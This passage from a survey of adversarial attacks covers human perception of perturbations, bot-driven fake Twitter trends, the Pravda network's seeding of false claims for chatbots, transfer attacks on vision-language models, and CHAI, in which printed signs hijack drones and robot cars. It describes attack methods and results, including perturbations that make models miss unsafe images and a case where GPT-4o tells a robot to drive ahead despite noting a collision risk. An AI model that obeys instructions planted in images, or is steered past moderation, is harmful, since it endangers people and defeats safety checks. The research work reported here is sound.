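People made more mistakes with the correctly oriented perturbation than with the inverted one. In a later analysis of the same data, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points, and the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.66. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores, and psychologists usually call 0.5 medium. When neither answer was right, more than half the time people picked the one the perturbation favored. This result is harder to explain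 by loss of image quality alone.

Viewers with unlimited time generally weren't fooled, but Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found a small difference in a 2023 follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (*Nature Communications*). When 50 people sorted cats from dogs without a time limit, they were wrong 13.5% of the time with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The large perturbation may therefore have covered up useful details, which could also explain some of the effect in the flashed images.

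The follow-up's main experiments used neither the flashes nor the large perturbations. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named category. The maximum change to any pixel was set at 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Because both versions showed the same thing, participants couldn't choose between them by the picture's obvious content.

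| Participants | The two versions | Choices in the predicted direction (95% interval, all sizes combined) | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less so | 53–55% | One version may just look sharper |
| 396 | A picture altered toward "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation mirrored | 55–57% | One version may look more distorted |
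| 389 | A picture altered toward "cat", and the same picture altered toward "truck" | 55–57% | People may interpret an odd question differently |

(The categories varied, and these are examples.) In the last experiment, the researchers asked about both categories using the same pair of images, and people's answers changed depending on which category they were asked about. Someone who preferred the cleaner picture would have chosen the same one each time.

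The effect remained at 2 steps, but it was tiny. In the last experiment, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at that size, where guessing would give 50%, and the effect size was about 0.2. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images followed the perturbation on 85.3% of trials.

This is good evidence that the perturbations aren't meaningless noise to people. Human vision may be somewhat sensitive to the faint non-robust features described in the first section, though it seems to give them very little weight. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single images and asked what they depicted, people made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps. The researchers raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem more trustworthy, but they didn't test anything like this.

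How much people and machines agree also depends on the pictures and the answers people can choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict how a machine would label strange images, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial cues such as color, helped by a short list of options. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. The images in these studies were often bizarre, so the results are limited evidence about the subtle changes in the later experiments.

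### Unseen, misread or simply harmless

"Unnoticeable" can mean that people cannot see the change, that they see it but take it for something ordinary, or that they see it clearly but it doesn't affect their judgment. Papers on adversarial attacks often do not distinguish between these meanings.

**Changes nobody can see** are mostly digital. The one-step changes to bird photographs are nearly invisible, and so is the digital patch in *IAP* (2025). In that study, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered and unaltered images. They picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time when it had this patch and 94.5% of the time when it had an ordinary one.

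Physical changes are rarely this subtle. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, describe a three-way trade-off between how well an attack works, how stealthy it is, and how well it survives changes in the scene. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack that partly avoids this problem by marking traffic signs with fluorescent ink that stays invisible until the attacker shines ultraviolet light on it. Someone who inspects the sign beforehand sees nothing wrong, but the markings are visible during the attack.

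**Changes that people misread** are fully visible. They include the gray marks that resemble wear and patches designed to look like logos, graffiti or shirt prints. In *CapGen* (2024), people rated naturalness on a seven-point scale, giving a conventional patch 1.73, a patch matched to its surroundings 4.64 and common textures 5.86. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), viewers ranked patches made with an image generator as more natural than earlier designs, and some of the 114 participants preferred them to real images.

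Li and colleagues asked 126 people to rate how natural cars looked in simulated street scenes, with some of the cars covered in attack patterns. Even the most natural-looking attack scored only 2.77 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for clean cars. Ratings also rose by up to about 35% with changes in distance, angle and lighting, so a researcher can make a pattern seem stealthier by photographing it from farther away.

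When people are busy with another task, whether an image change looks natural may matter less than whether it draws their attention. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) used stripes of sunlight on a shaded road, which lane-detection software detected as painted lines. In simulated driving, 83.6% of participants did not notice the pattern, although it was bright enough to see. This figure can't be compared directly with Redgrave and Czajka's because their participants' only task was to look for alterations.

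Patterns that make a system see a traffic sign where there is none can also fail if people see a sign there, because the attacker has then just made a fake sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, found that 68% of participants recognized an earlier method's images as traffic signs. Those images look natural, but they often still contained the word "STOP" or a readable number.

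Elsayed and colleagues stress that, by definition, an adversarial input only has to cause a mistake and need not be imperceptible. A garish patch on a jacket or bold stripes on a truck, for example, may confuse a detector while everyone nearby still sees a person or a truck.

Such a change works best when nobody is checking the system's output. In a car with driver assistance, a driver who sees something odd on the road can take over. Redgrave and Czajka point out that an operator who can see that an image has been altered can usually explain the model's error afterward. A one-step change makes the error harder to explain because the picture looks fine.

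## Automated accounts that manipulate trending lists and chatbots

Black-box attacks also work on software that judges online content. Twitter (now X) displays a list of currently popular topics, called trends. The company keeps the algorithm that picks them private, so outsiders see only the list. The attacker supplies posts rather than altered pictures, usually through automated accounts known as bots.

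### Posts deleted before the topic trends

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on Turkish Twitter trends that began in 2015. "Astroturfing" means faking grassroots support, and the attack is "ephemeral" because its posts disappear almost at once.

Twitter refreshed its trends every five minutes from recent posts, without checking whether those posts still existed. An attacker could therefore make a keyword trend by having hundreds of accounts post it within a few minutes and then delete the posts, usually within ten minutes. Researchers timed 1,650 fake trends and found that in 70.6% of cases, the accounts had deleted all the sampled attack posts before the keyword reached the list. No one who clicked on the topic could see how it had started, and the attacker's client could post first and appear at the top of the results.

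Each post combined the keyword with random words from a Turkish word list, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which was apparently enough to get past the spam filters. Deleting the posts also helped attackers hide from the owners of hijacked accounts. The researchers inspected 1,031 of the accounts, and 486 looked as if a real person was still using them. They interviewed 13 owners, who either hadn't known about the hijacking or felt unable to stop it and didn't think it mattered much.

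### Counting the fake trends

Elmas and colleagues began by opening a new Twitter account as a trap, because searching for old posts would have missed the attacks. They signed the account up for a "free followers" scheme that collected passwords and advertised itself through fake trends. Over the next six months, the attackers posted and quickly deleted 563 tweets from the account.

The researchers then used a public archive of 1% of all tweets, which also records deletions. After labeling several thousand trends by hand, they chose a simple rule that counted nonsense posts containing a trend's keyword. The rule classified the trend as fake if the archive held at least four such posts that users had deleted, and if those made up more than 45% of the total. Four posts in a 1% sample correspond to about 400 on Twitter. On trends held out for testing, the rule caught 98.9% of the fakes and flagged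 no genuine ones.

Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule found 32,895 fake trends, with 19,485 different keywords, and 108,682 accounts that took part. These are minimum figures, because a 1% sample misses smaller attacks. The attack success rate, the share of attacked hashtags that reached the list, was 94.8%, which is probably too high for the same reason.

To measure how much of the list was fake, the researchers recorded the top 50 trends every five minutes from June 18 to September 1, 2019. These are the daily averages:

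| List | Fake share of trends reaching the top 5 | Fake share of trends reaching the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| Worldwide | 13.7% | 19.7% |

The Turkish top-five figure peaked at 68.4%, four days before a rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election, so that summer may not have been typical. Fake trends made up only 6.6% of the top 50 in Turkey over the full four years. Attackers aimed for the top of the list, where people would see the keyword, and usually got there within about five minutes, while other trends typically took an hour.

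Most of this manipulation was done for money. About a third of the fake keywords in 2019 were advertisements, mainly for betting sites, and another eighth were political. The same groups of accounts promoted rival parties, which suggests that the attackers sold trends to anyone who paid. One customer, a Ponzi scheme called ÇiftlikBank, used 29 fake trends to look like a growing company before its head fled with $129 million.

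### Removing accounts without fixing the algorithm

Elmas and colleagues reported the attack to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the first report and replied to the second that it would pass the details to the relevant team. According to a later version of the paper, the attacks were still going on in February 2021. The researchers had suggested a simple fix, counting deletions against a keyword when ranking it.

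Twitter did remove accounts, often thousands at a time. Elmas (2023) followed about 212,000 attacking accounts in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*. After more than 10,000 of them stopped attacking in October and November 2021, the average fake share of Turkey's top five trends fell from 30% to 10% by March 2022, but it was back at 20% by November 2022. The attackers seem to have kept accounts in reserve, or bought them from someone who did, since 65% of the accounts still on Twitter had first attacked more than a year after they were created. In April 2023, a month before a national election, the daily fake share ranged from 9% to 35%.

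### False claims written for chatbots

Chatbots can pick up false claims from the web in two ways. A developer may include a false page in the training data, which would make the attack a poisoning attack. Or the chatbot may find the page while searching the web to answer a question and use it as a source. The attacker then changes only the model's input, as in an evasion attack.

The Pravda network, which is separate from the newspaper Pravda, is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955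 visitors a month. The nonprofit therefore suspected that the articles were meant for the large language models (LLMs) that chatbots run on, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

Two groups tested whether this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported its results in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The academics Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported theirs in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. The two headline results differ by a factor of more than six.

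| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test published or run | Published March 2025 | Run on April 22, 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 of the same brands |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded three ways | 13 questions, each asked four times per chatbot in two countries |
| Wording | Neutral, leading or meant to produce misinformation | Neutral, with a yes-or-no answer |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
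| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two tests' results are much closer on links than on repeated claims, so most of the dispute is about how to ask the questions and score the answers. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which falsely assumes that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had. The academics asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and their appendix (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*) lists no answer to this question that linked to a Pravda site.

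NewsGuard wrote a third of its prompts in the role of a "malign actor" seeking misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Its published totals combine the malign-actor prompts with the neutral ones, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would get a false answer.

Timing may have mattered too. Five of the academics' 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which explained why the claims in them were false and had been public for weeks by then. A chatbot that searched the web could have found it. Chatbots also improved in NewsGuard's own tests. In March, they repeated the false claim or failed to answer in about 52% of responses. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) for May put that figure at 24%, though the questions may have changed.

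### Grooming or a shortage of other sources

Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that the links they did find resulted from data voids rather than broad influence by the Pravda network. A data void is a topic that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 answers that linked to the network's sites were responses to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no links. If the network had broadly influenced the chatbots, its sites should have turned up on all kinds of questions.

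That is a weak basis for ruling out grooming, since only three of the 13 questions were about well-known claims. The researchers call the study preliminary and accept that someone could target data voids on purpose. But the network may not be responsible for every false answer. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and it never linked to a Pravda site. It could have used one without citing it, or got the claim elsewhere.

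Larger tests in 2026 suggest that the results depend mostly on the choice of questions. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to write 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on ordinary news about Ukraine. They collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even on the propaganda topics, fewer than 10% of answers matched the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions.

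The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, by contrast asked only about data voids. In its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers, including answers that questioned the claim or named its source. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in about a third.

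A study by the British think tank Demos falls between these extremes. It looked at claims from a single Russian front organization under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% refuted them.

GDI also tried blocking 191 sites linked to hostile states. In a test on Claude, this cut the number of answers that drew on those sites from 30 of 34 to one. It didn't noticeably change how many answers agreed with the false claim (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample was too small to be sure. NewsGuard had predicted this problem because the Pravda network mostly copies claims also found elsewhere.

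Data voids are only part of the explanation. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election for a NATO-accredited research center. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. They appeared most often on well-documented topics, where there was no data void. The answers were generally factual, and the share citing these sources didn't rise before the vote, so the researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants select sources.

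Only 1% of those hostile citations came from the Pravda network, while most came from openly Russian state media and institutions. A count of all state-linked citations can therefore be high even if the covert network has little effect. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a Washington think tank memo, found that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most answers about international conflicts, but it counted material aligned with the interests of any US adversary.

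*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, but *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

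This evidence makes it hard to defend the claim that the Pravda network has broadly changed what chatbots say. A false story that nobody else has covered could still plausibly show up in an answer, especially if the user's question assumes the story is true.

### How this compares with fooling perception

Attackers who create fake trends don't know how the trending algorithm works, but every few minutes they can see whether a keyword has made the list, and how high it ranks. Some of their tactics seem to be guesses about what makes a keyword trend. They gave posts false locations, and bots that reported more than one location appeared to travel an average of 24,582 kilometers in a week. They also advertised the same business under slightly different keywords, perhaps because they thought the algorithm favored new ones. If a keyword failed, they could try again with different wording or more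 accounts.

Anyone can query a chatbot directly, but its answers to the same question can vary. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village and got four kinds of answer, from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. An attacker would have to ask many times before and after publishing a false page to tell whether the page had any effect. None of these studies shows that the Pravda network's operators run such tests.

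A false page can also affect several chatbots at once, which resembles transfer. Eight of the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cite sources, and seven of those linked to the network. The attacker needs no surrogate model for this, because the chatbots draw on the same public web. The network's content can also reach chatbots indirectly through Wikipedia, a common source of training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors used the network's sites as sources.

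The biggest difference is that these attacks involve no small perturbation, since a fake trend has no original to stay close to and no limit ε. The attacker's main problem in the toy classifier is finding the right sign for each tiny change, but every extra post pushes a trending keyword up, so here the attacker needs enough accounts rather than a clever search. The nonsense posts would look odd to readers, but the attackers delete them before many people see them.

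With chatbots, placement can matter more than volume. One page may be enough to mislead a chatbot if it is the only one on its topic, whereas millions of articles may have little effect where good sources are plentiful. Even an accurate summary of the page can mislead the user, because the page itself is false. This differs from an attack that puts written instructions in an image for the model to follow, since the page contains only a false claim.

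Fake trends can also become real. In September 2018, bots pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto Turkey's trending list. Real users then took it up, many of them to object, and it became a national controversy. By the time researchers collected the posts, the bots' posts were gone, and Elmas found at least five studies that had attributed the hashtag to the public.

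## Models that read both images and text

Most of the chatbots in the last section also accept pictures. They use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. Researchers have begun to use such models to make decisions for drones and cars. The models' answers don't come from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can try to make a model give almost any description of a picture.

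### How a picture becomes something like words

A language model splits text into short pieces and turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder does much the same with a picture. It cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each, often with one more for the whole picture. An encoder with 16-by-16-pixel patches divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A small connecting network converts the vectors into the format the language model uses for text, and the language model processes them together with the user's question.

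Many vision encoders are versions of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which learned from pictures and their captions. Its training gave each picture a vector that points in a similar direction to its caption's vector. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

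An outsider can attack this design in two ways. One is to use CLIP, which is free to download, as a surrogate model and compute a faint perturbation that moves one picture's vector toward another's. If the target's encoder responds similarly, the language model receives vectors close to those of the wrong picture. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI* that many systems use the same encoders, such as CLIP, and therefore have the same weaknesses.

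The other method is to put legible words in the scene. Irrelevant text in a picture shifts CLIP's vector toward the meaning of the words and away from what the picture shows, according to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026). The language model may also treat the words on a sign as an instruction, because it receives them alongside the user's question.

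### Moving one picture's vector toward another's

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced a method called M-Attack. It starts with a source picture and a target picture of something else. In each round, the program takes a random crop of each, resizes both crops to full size and passes them through three surrogates, all versions of CLIP. It then adjusts the source's pixels slightly to raise the average similarity:

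(1/3) Σ cos(fⱼ(crop of x + δ), fⱼ(crop of t)), summed over j = 1, 2, 3

Here x is the source picture, δ the perturbation, t the target picture and fⱼ the vector that surrogate j computes. No pixel may change by more than 16 of 255 brightness steps. The attacker never queries the commercial model while making the picture and relies entirely on transfer.

The crops are the main innovation. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures instead, they got the highest similarity between the two pictures' vectors but the lowest success on commercial models, because the perturbation fit the surrogates too closely. With crops, the perturbation has to suggest the target in many overlapping views, which builds up recognizable detail, especially near the center. Earlier attacks left nearly uniform noise, and the models under attack sometimes described the results as "blurry" or "abstract".

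To judge success, the researchers asked the commercial model to caption both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then scored the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 pictures, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o, 95% against GPT-4.5 and 94% against o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The best earlier attack succeeded 42% of the time against GPT-4o. M-Attack was less successful against Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29%).

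A score of 0.3 is a low threshold. The researchers also listed several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many appeared in the model's description of the altered image. With M-Attack, GPT-4o's description contained at least one keyword 82% of the time, but all of them only 13% of the time.

The main results used a perturbation limit of 16 steps, twice the size that most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants could spot when looking for changes. At 8 steps, the success rate on GPT-4o was still 82%, but at 4 steps it fell to 26%.

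### The same approach against models of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models in that test. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran M-Attack on newer models and compared it with their own O-Attack, which uses the same three surrogates. M-Attack matches only the output of each surrogate's final layer. Nie and colleagues found that several earlier layers also capture a picture's meaning, and that some of them resemble the layers of other vision-language models more closely than the final one. O-Attack therefore matches a range of late layers. It uses captions as well as pictures, and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the search so that the perturbation can't depend on any one of them.

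Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a different attack, IAU-FOA, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The attack matches groups of similar patches as well as the whole picture, and varies brightness and color balance during the search. They tested it in August 2026 on models that were recent at the time.

| Attack | Surrogates | Similarity needed | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
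|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, original test | 3 | Above 0.3 | GPT-4o: 95% | Claude 3.5: 29% | Gemini 2.0: 78% |
| M-Attack, 2026 rerun | 3 | Above 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 29.1% | Claude 4.6: 42.8% | Gemini 3.1: 38.2% |
| O-Attack | 3 | Above 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |
| IAU-FOA | 5 | At least 0.5 | GPT-5.6, three versions: 55.7–61.4% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

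(All four rows allow changes of up to 16 steps per pixel.)

The bar for success rose between the first two rows, so they may overstate how much harder OpenAI's and Google's models became to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it applies one attack, an improved version of M-Attack, to old and new models with the same bar of 0.8. The success rate was 39.5% on GPT-4o and 5.5% on GPT-5.4, so OpenAI's newer model resisted this attack better. The rate fell only slightly for Google's models, from 14.7% on Gemini 2.5 to 11.1% on Gemini 3.1.

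Anthropic's models seem to have become easier to fool. M-Attack's success rate was higher on Claude 4.6 than on Claude 3.5, even though the newer test used a stricter standard for success.

Better attacks have since undone most of OpenAI's gain. O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 more than twice as often as M-Attack, with the same surrogates and the same limit on how much each pixel could change. Across the 24 models that Nie and colleagues tested, O-Attack's success rate ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA v1.6. With the pixel limit halved to 8 steps, it still succeeded 47.7% of the time on average against six commercial models.

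These attacks rarely produce a near-perfect match. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) sets the threshold for such a match at 0.9. Its attack met that threshold in only 3.3% of attempts on the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 and 15.0% on the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6.

An attacker may not need a close match, though. To get a violent picture past a moderation system, the attacker only has to make the model describe something harmless. Nie and colleagues also asked models whether pictures contained unsafe content such as violence. O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%.

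### Signs that the model obeys

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readable signs could take over machines that rely on a vision-language model. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

This attack assumes that the attacker knows the machine's task and the operator's standing instructions to the model, and can query the model beforehand. A second language model suggests short phrases, and a program pastes each one into sample images as a sign. The target model's answers show which phrases work. The program then searches for a combination of wording and colors that works across many images, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture.

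The researchers tried this on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public parameters, in three tasks:

- A drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and a sign on the crowded roof presents it as the safe choice.
- A driving system called DriveLM has to choose an action, such as stopping for pedestrians, and a sign tells it to do something else.
- A drone running a tracker called CloudTrack is looking for a police car, and someone has put a police label on a civilian car.

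They also printed signs on paper for a small robot car. A second robot car blocked its path, so the right decision was to stop. A sign on or beside the blocking car carried an instruction to go ahead. The researchers photographed the scene through the robot's camera in different positions and lighting.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
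| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The figures show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images that were not used to design the sign. The columns without a sign provide a baseline, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake without one. InternVL did so in a third of the driving images, and the ranges reported with and without the sign overlap, so its driving result is weak evidence that the sign had an effect.

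The robot figures count commands per photograph, not collisions. For the landing task, the researchers also simulated complete flights in which the drone chose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there labeled it safe.

In one robot test, GPT-4o's explanation did include the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but its output still directed the robot to proceed and listed the sign as evidence that this was safe.

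A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, unsuitable words in carefully chosen colors fooled GPT-4o 6.3% of the time, while well-chosen words in plain colors fooled it 25.5% of the time. Choosing words and colors together raised the rate to 72.8% on the images used in the search. A sign designed for a single image did even better on that image, but it fooled the model only 48.4% of the time on new images, compared with 71.4% for a sign designed on multiple images.

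Text in a picture can also mislead a model without giving an order. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark of pictures with misleading words, which lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. Handwritten words and words added by software had similar effects.

### What each attack needs and who would notice

**Visibility.** A faint perturbation is meant to be hard to notice, though at 16 steps people may still see it. Even some models report something odd. Seed 2.0 described one altered picture as "distorted" and "glitched", although it still reported the boats from the target picture. A sign is in plain sight, and anyone who can read it may wonder why it is there. Burbano and colleagues got signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English to work in individual examples, which would hide the meaning from passers-by who don't know the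 language.

O-Attack depends on surrogate models to make its perturbation, and its average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% with three surrogates to 60.0% with one. Making a picture with all three took about four minutes on one graphics card. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports steering commercial models with one perturbation that works on many pictures, so an attacker may not need a new computation for each one. CHAI needs no surrogate, but the attacker has to try phrases for the sign on the target model and know its standing instructions, which a company may keep secret. An attacker who only wants the model to mislabel a car could probably guess the right words.

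Signs have the clearest advantage when an attack must work **through a camera**. Printed CHAI signs worked despite changes in lighting and position, whereas the tests of M-Attack, O-Attack and IAU-FOA above used image files. Some of the processing that Jia and colleagues applied to their files gives a rough idea of what a camera might do. IAU-FOA's average success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% under ordinary JPEG compression, and to 60.5% under a filter that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its immediate neighborhood. Neither reproduces a change of distance or angle, so these results don't show that a printed version would work on a passing drone.

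Attacks that use signs are also limited by whether the model can read them. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) studied text attacks across font sizes and visual conditions and concluded that models differ too much for one defense to suit them all.

The faint perturbation suits an attacker who can upload a file, for example to a service that screens images, while the sign suits one who can only place objects in a camera's view.

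### Whether larger models are safer

The larger version of Qwen2.5-VL was no harder to fool than the smaller one. M-Attack fooled the 7-billion-parameter version 56.9% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 57.1% of the time. With the stronger IAU-FOA, the rates were 82.1% and 82.3%. This would make sense if most of the extra parameters were in the language model, because the attacks disrupt the vision encoder.

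*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested small commercial models by altering both a picture and its caption, then asking the models whether the two matched. The attack fooled GPT-5 Mini 49.5% of the time, but the smaller GPT-5 Nano only 34.6%. It fooled the Mini and Nano versions of the older GPT-4.1 about 72% of the time.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. Li and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's o1 was about as easy to fool as GPT-4o. They suggest this is because the reasoning happens only in text, while the vision components stay much the same. If the encoder has passed on a description of the wrong picture, longer reasoning may just add detail to the wrong answer.

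More capable models may be more vulnerable to signs. In every row of the CHAI table, GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign and more with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading, since a model must be able to read a sign to follow it. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differ in many ways besides reading ability. The gap was also smaller on the images used to design the signs, and in the police-car task the two models were about equally easy to fool on those images.

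Nie and colleagues' test of ordinary questions about pictures gives the most direct evidence that accuracy on normal images poorly predicts robustness. On unaltered pictures, Qwen 3.5 scored 78.8% and Grok 4.1 scored 45.2%. After O-Attack altered the pictures, they scored 20.5% and 14.1%, so Qwen's lead shrank from 34 percentage points to 6. GPT-5.4 fell from 69.6% to 21.9%, and Gemini 3.1 from 67.6% to 22.3%.

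## Altered road signs and the cars on sale

A car's camera photographs a road sign many times in the few seconds before the car passes it, each time from a slightly different place. An attacker who sticks a pattern on the sign can't change it between photographs, so the same pattern has to work in most of them, whatever the light. In 2017, Wired, Fortune and other general outlets reported that a few stickers could confuse a self-driving car. The research behind those reports used classifiers the researchers had built themselves. Researchers have since tested altered signs on cars on sale to the public only a handful of times, with success rates ranging from under 7% to 97%.

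### Why a pattern stops working from farther away

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that printed perturbations posed little threat to cars because cars move. They photographed real stop signs, added perturbations computed for the YOLO detector, and printed the altered and unaltered versions on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, equivalent to a few meters from a full-size sign. From 0.5 meters, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by one of the stronger attacks. From 1.5 meters, it detected 28% and 27%, so the perturbation had almost no effect.

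The toy model in the first section shows how this can happen. Take two neighboring pixels with weights of +0.01 and −0.01. The attacker darkens the first by 0.01 and brightens the second by 0.01, and both changes lower the score. From twice as far away, a single camera pixel covers both spots and records only their average brightness, which hasn't changed. Any detail too fine for the camera to resolve cancels out in the same way.

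Coarser patterns can instead work less well up close. One pattern, which the researchers had computed for a sign classifier, cut recognition to 70% of the normal rate at 0.5 meters, but to 23% at 1.5 meters. Each pattern seemed to work best at a particular distance, and a car approaching a sign soon moves past that distance.

Angle and light also make the attack harder, because a sign seen from the side looks narrower, which squeezes the pattern, and sun and shade change its brightness. Printers can't reproduce every color, and an attacker can't alter the trees or sky behind a real sign, whereas digital attacks often change the background too. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

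### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered the question with a method called Expectation over Transformation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

L(f(x + δ), y*)

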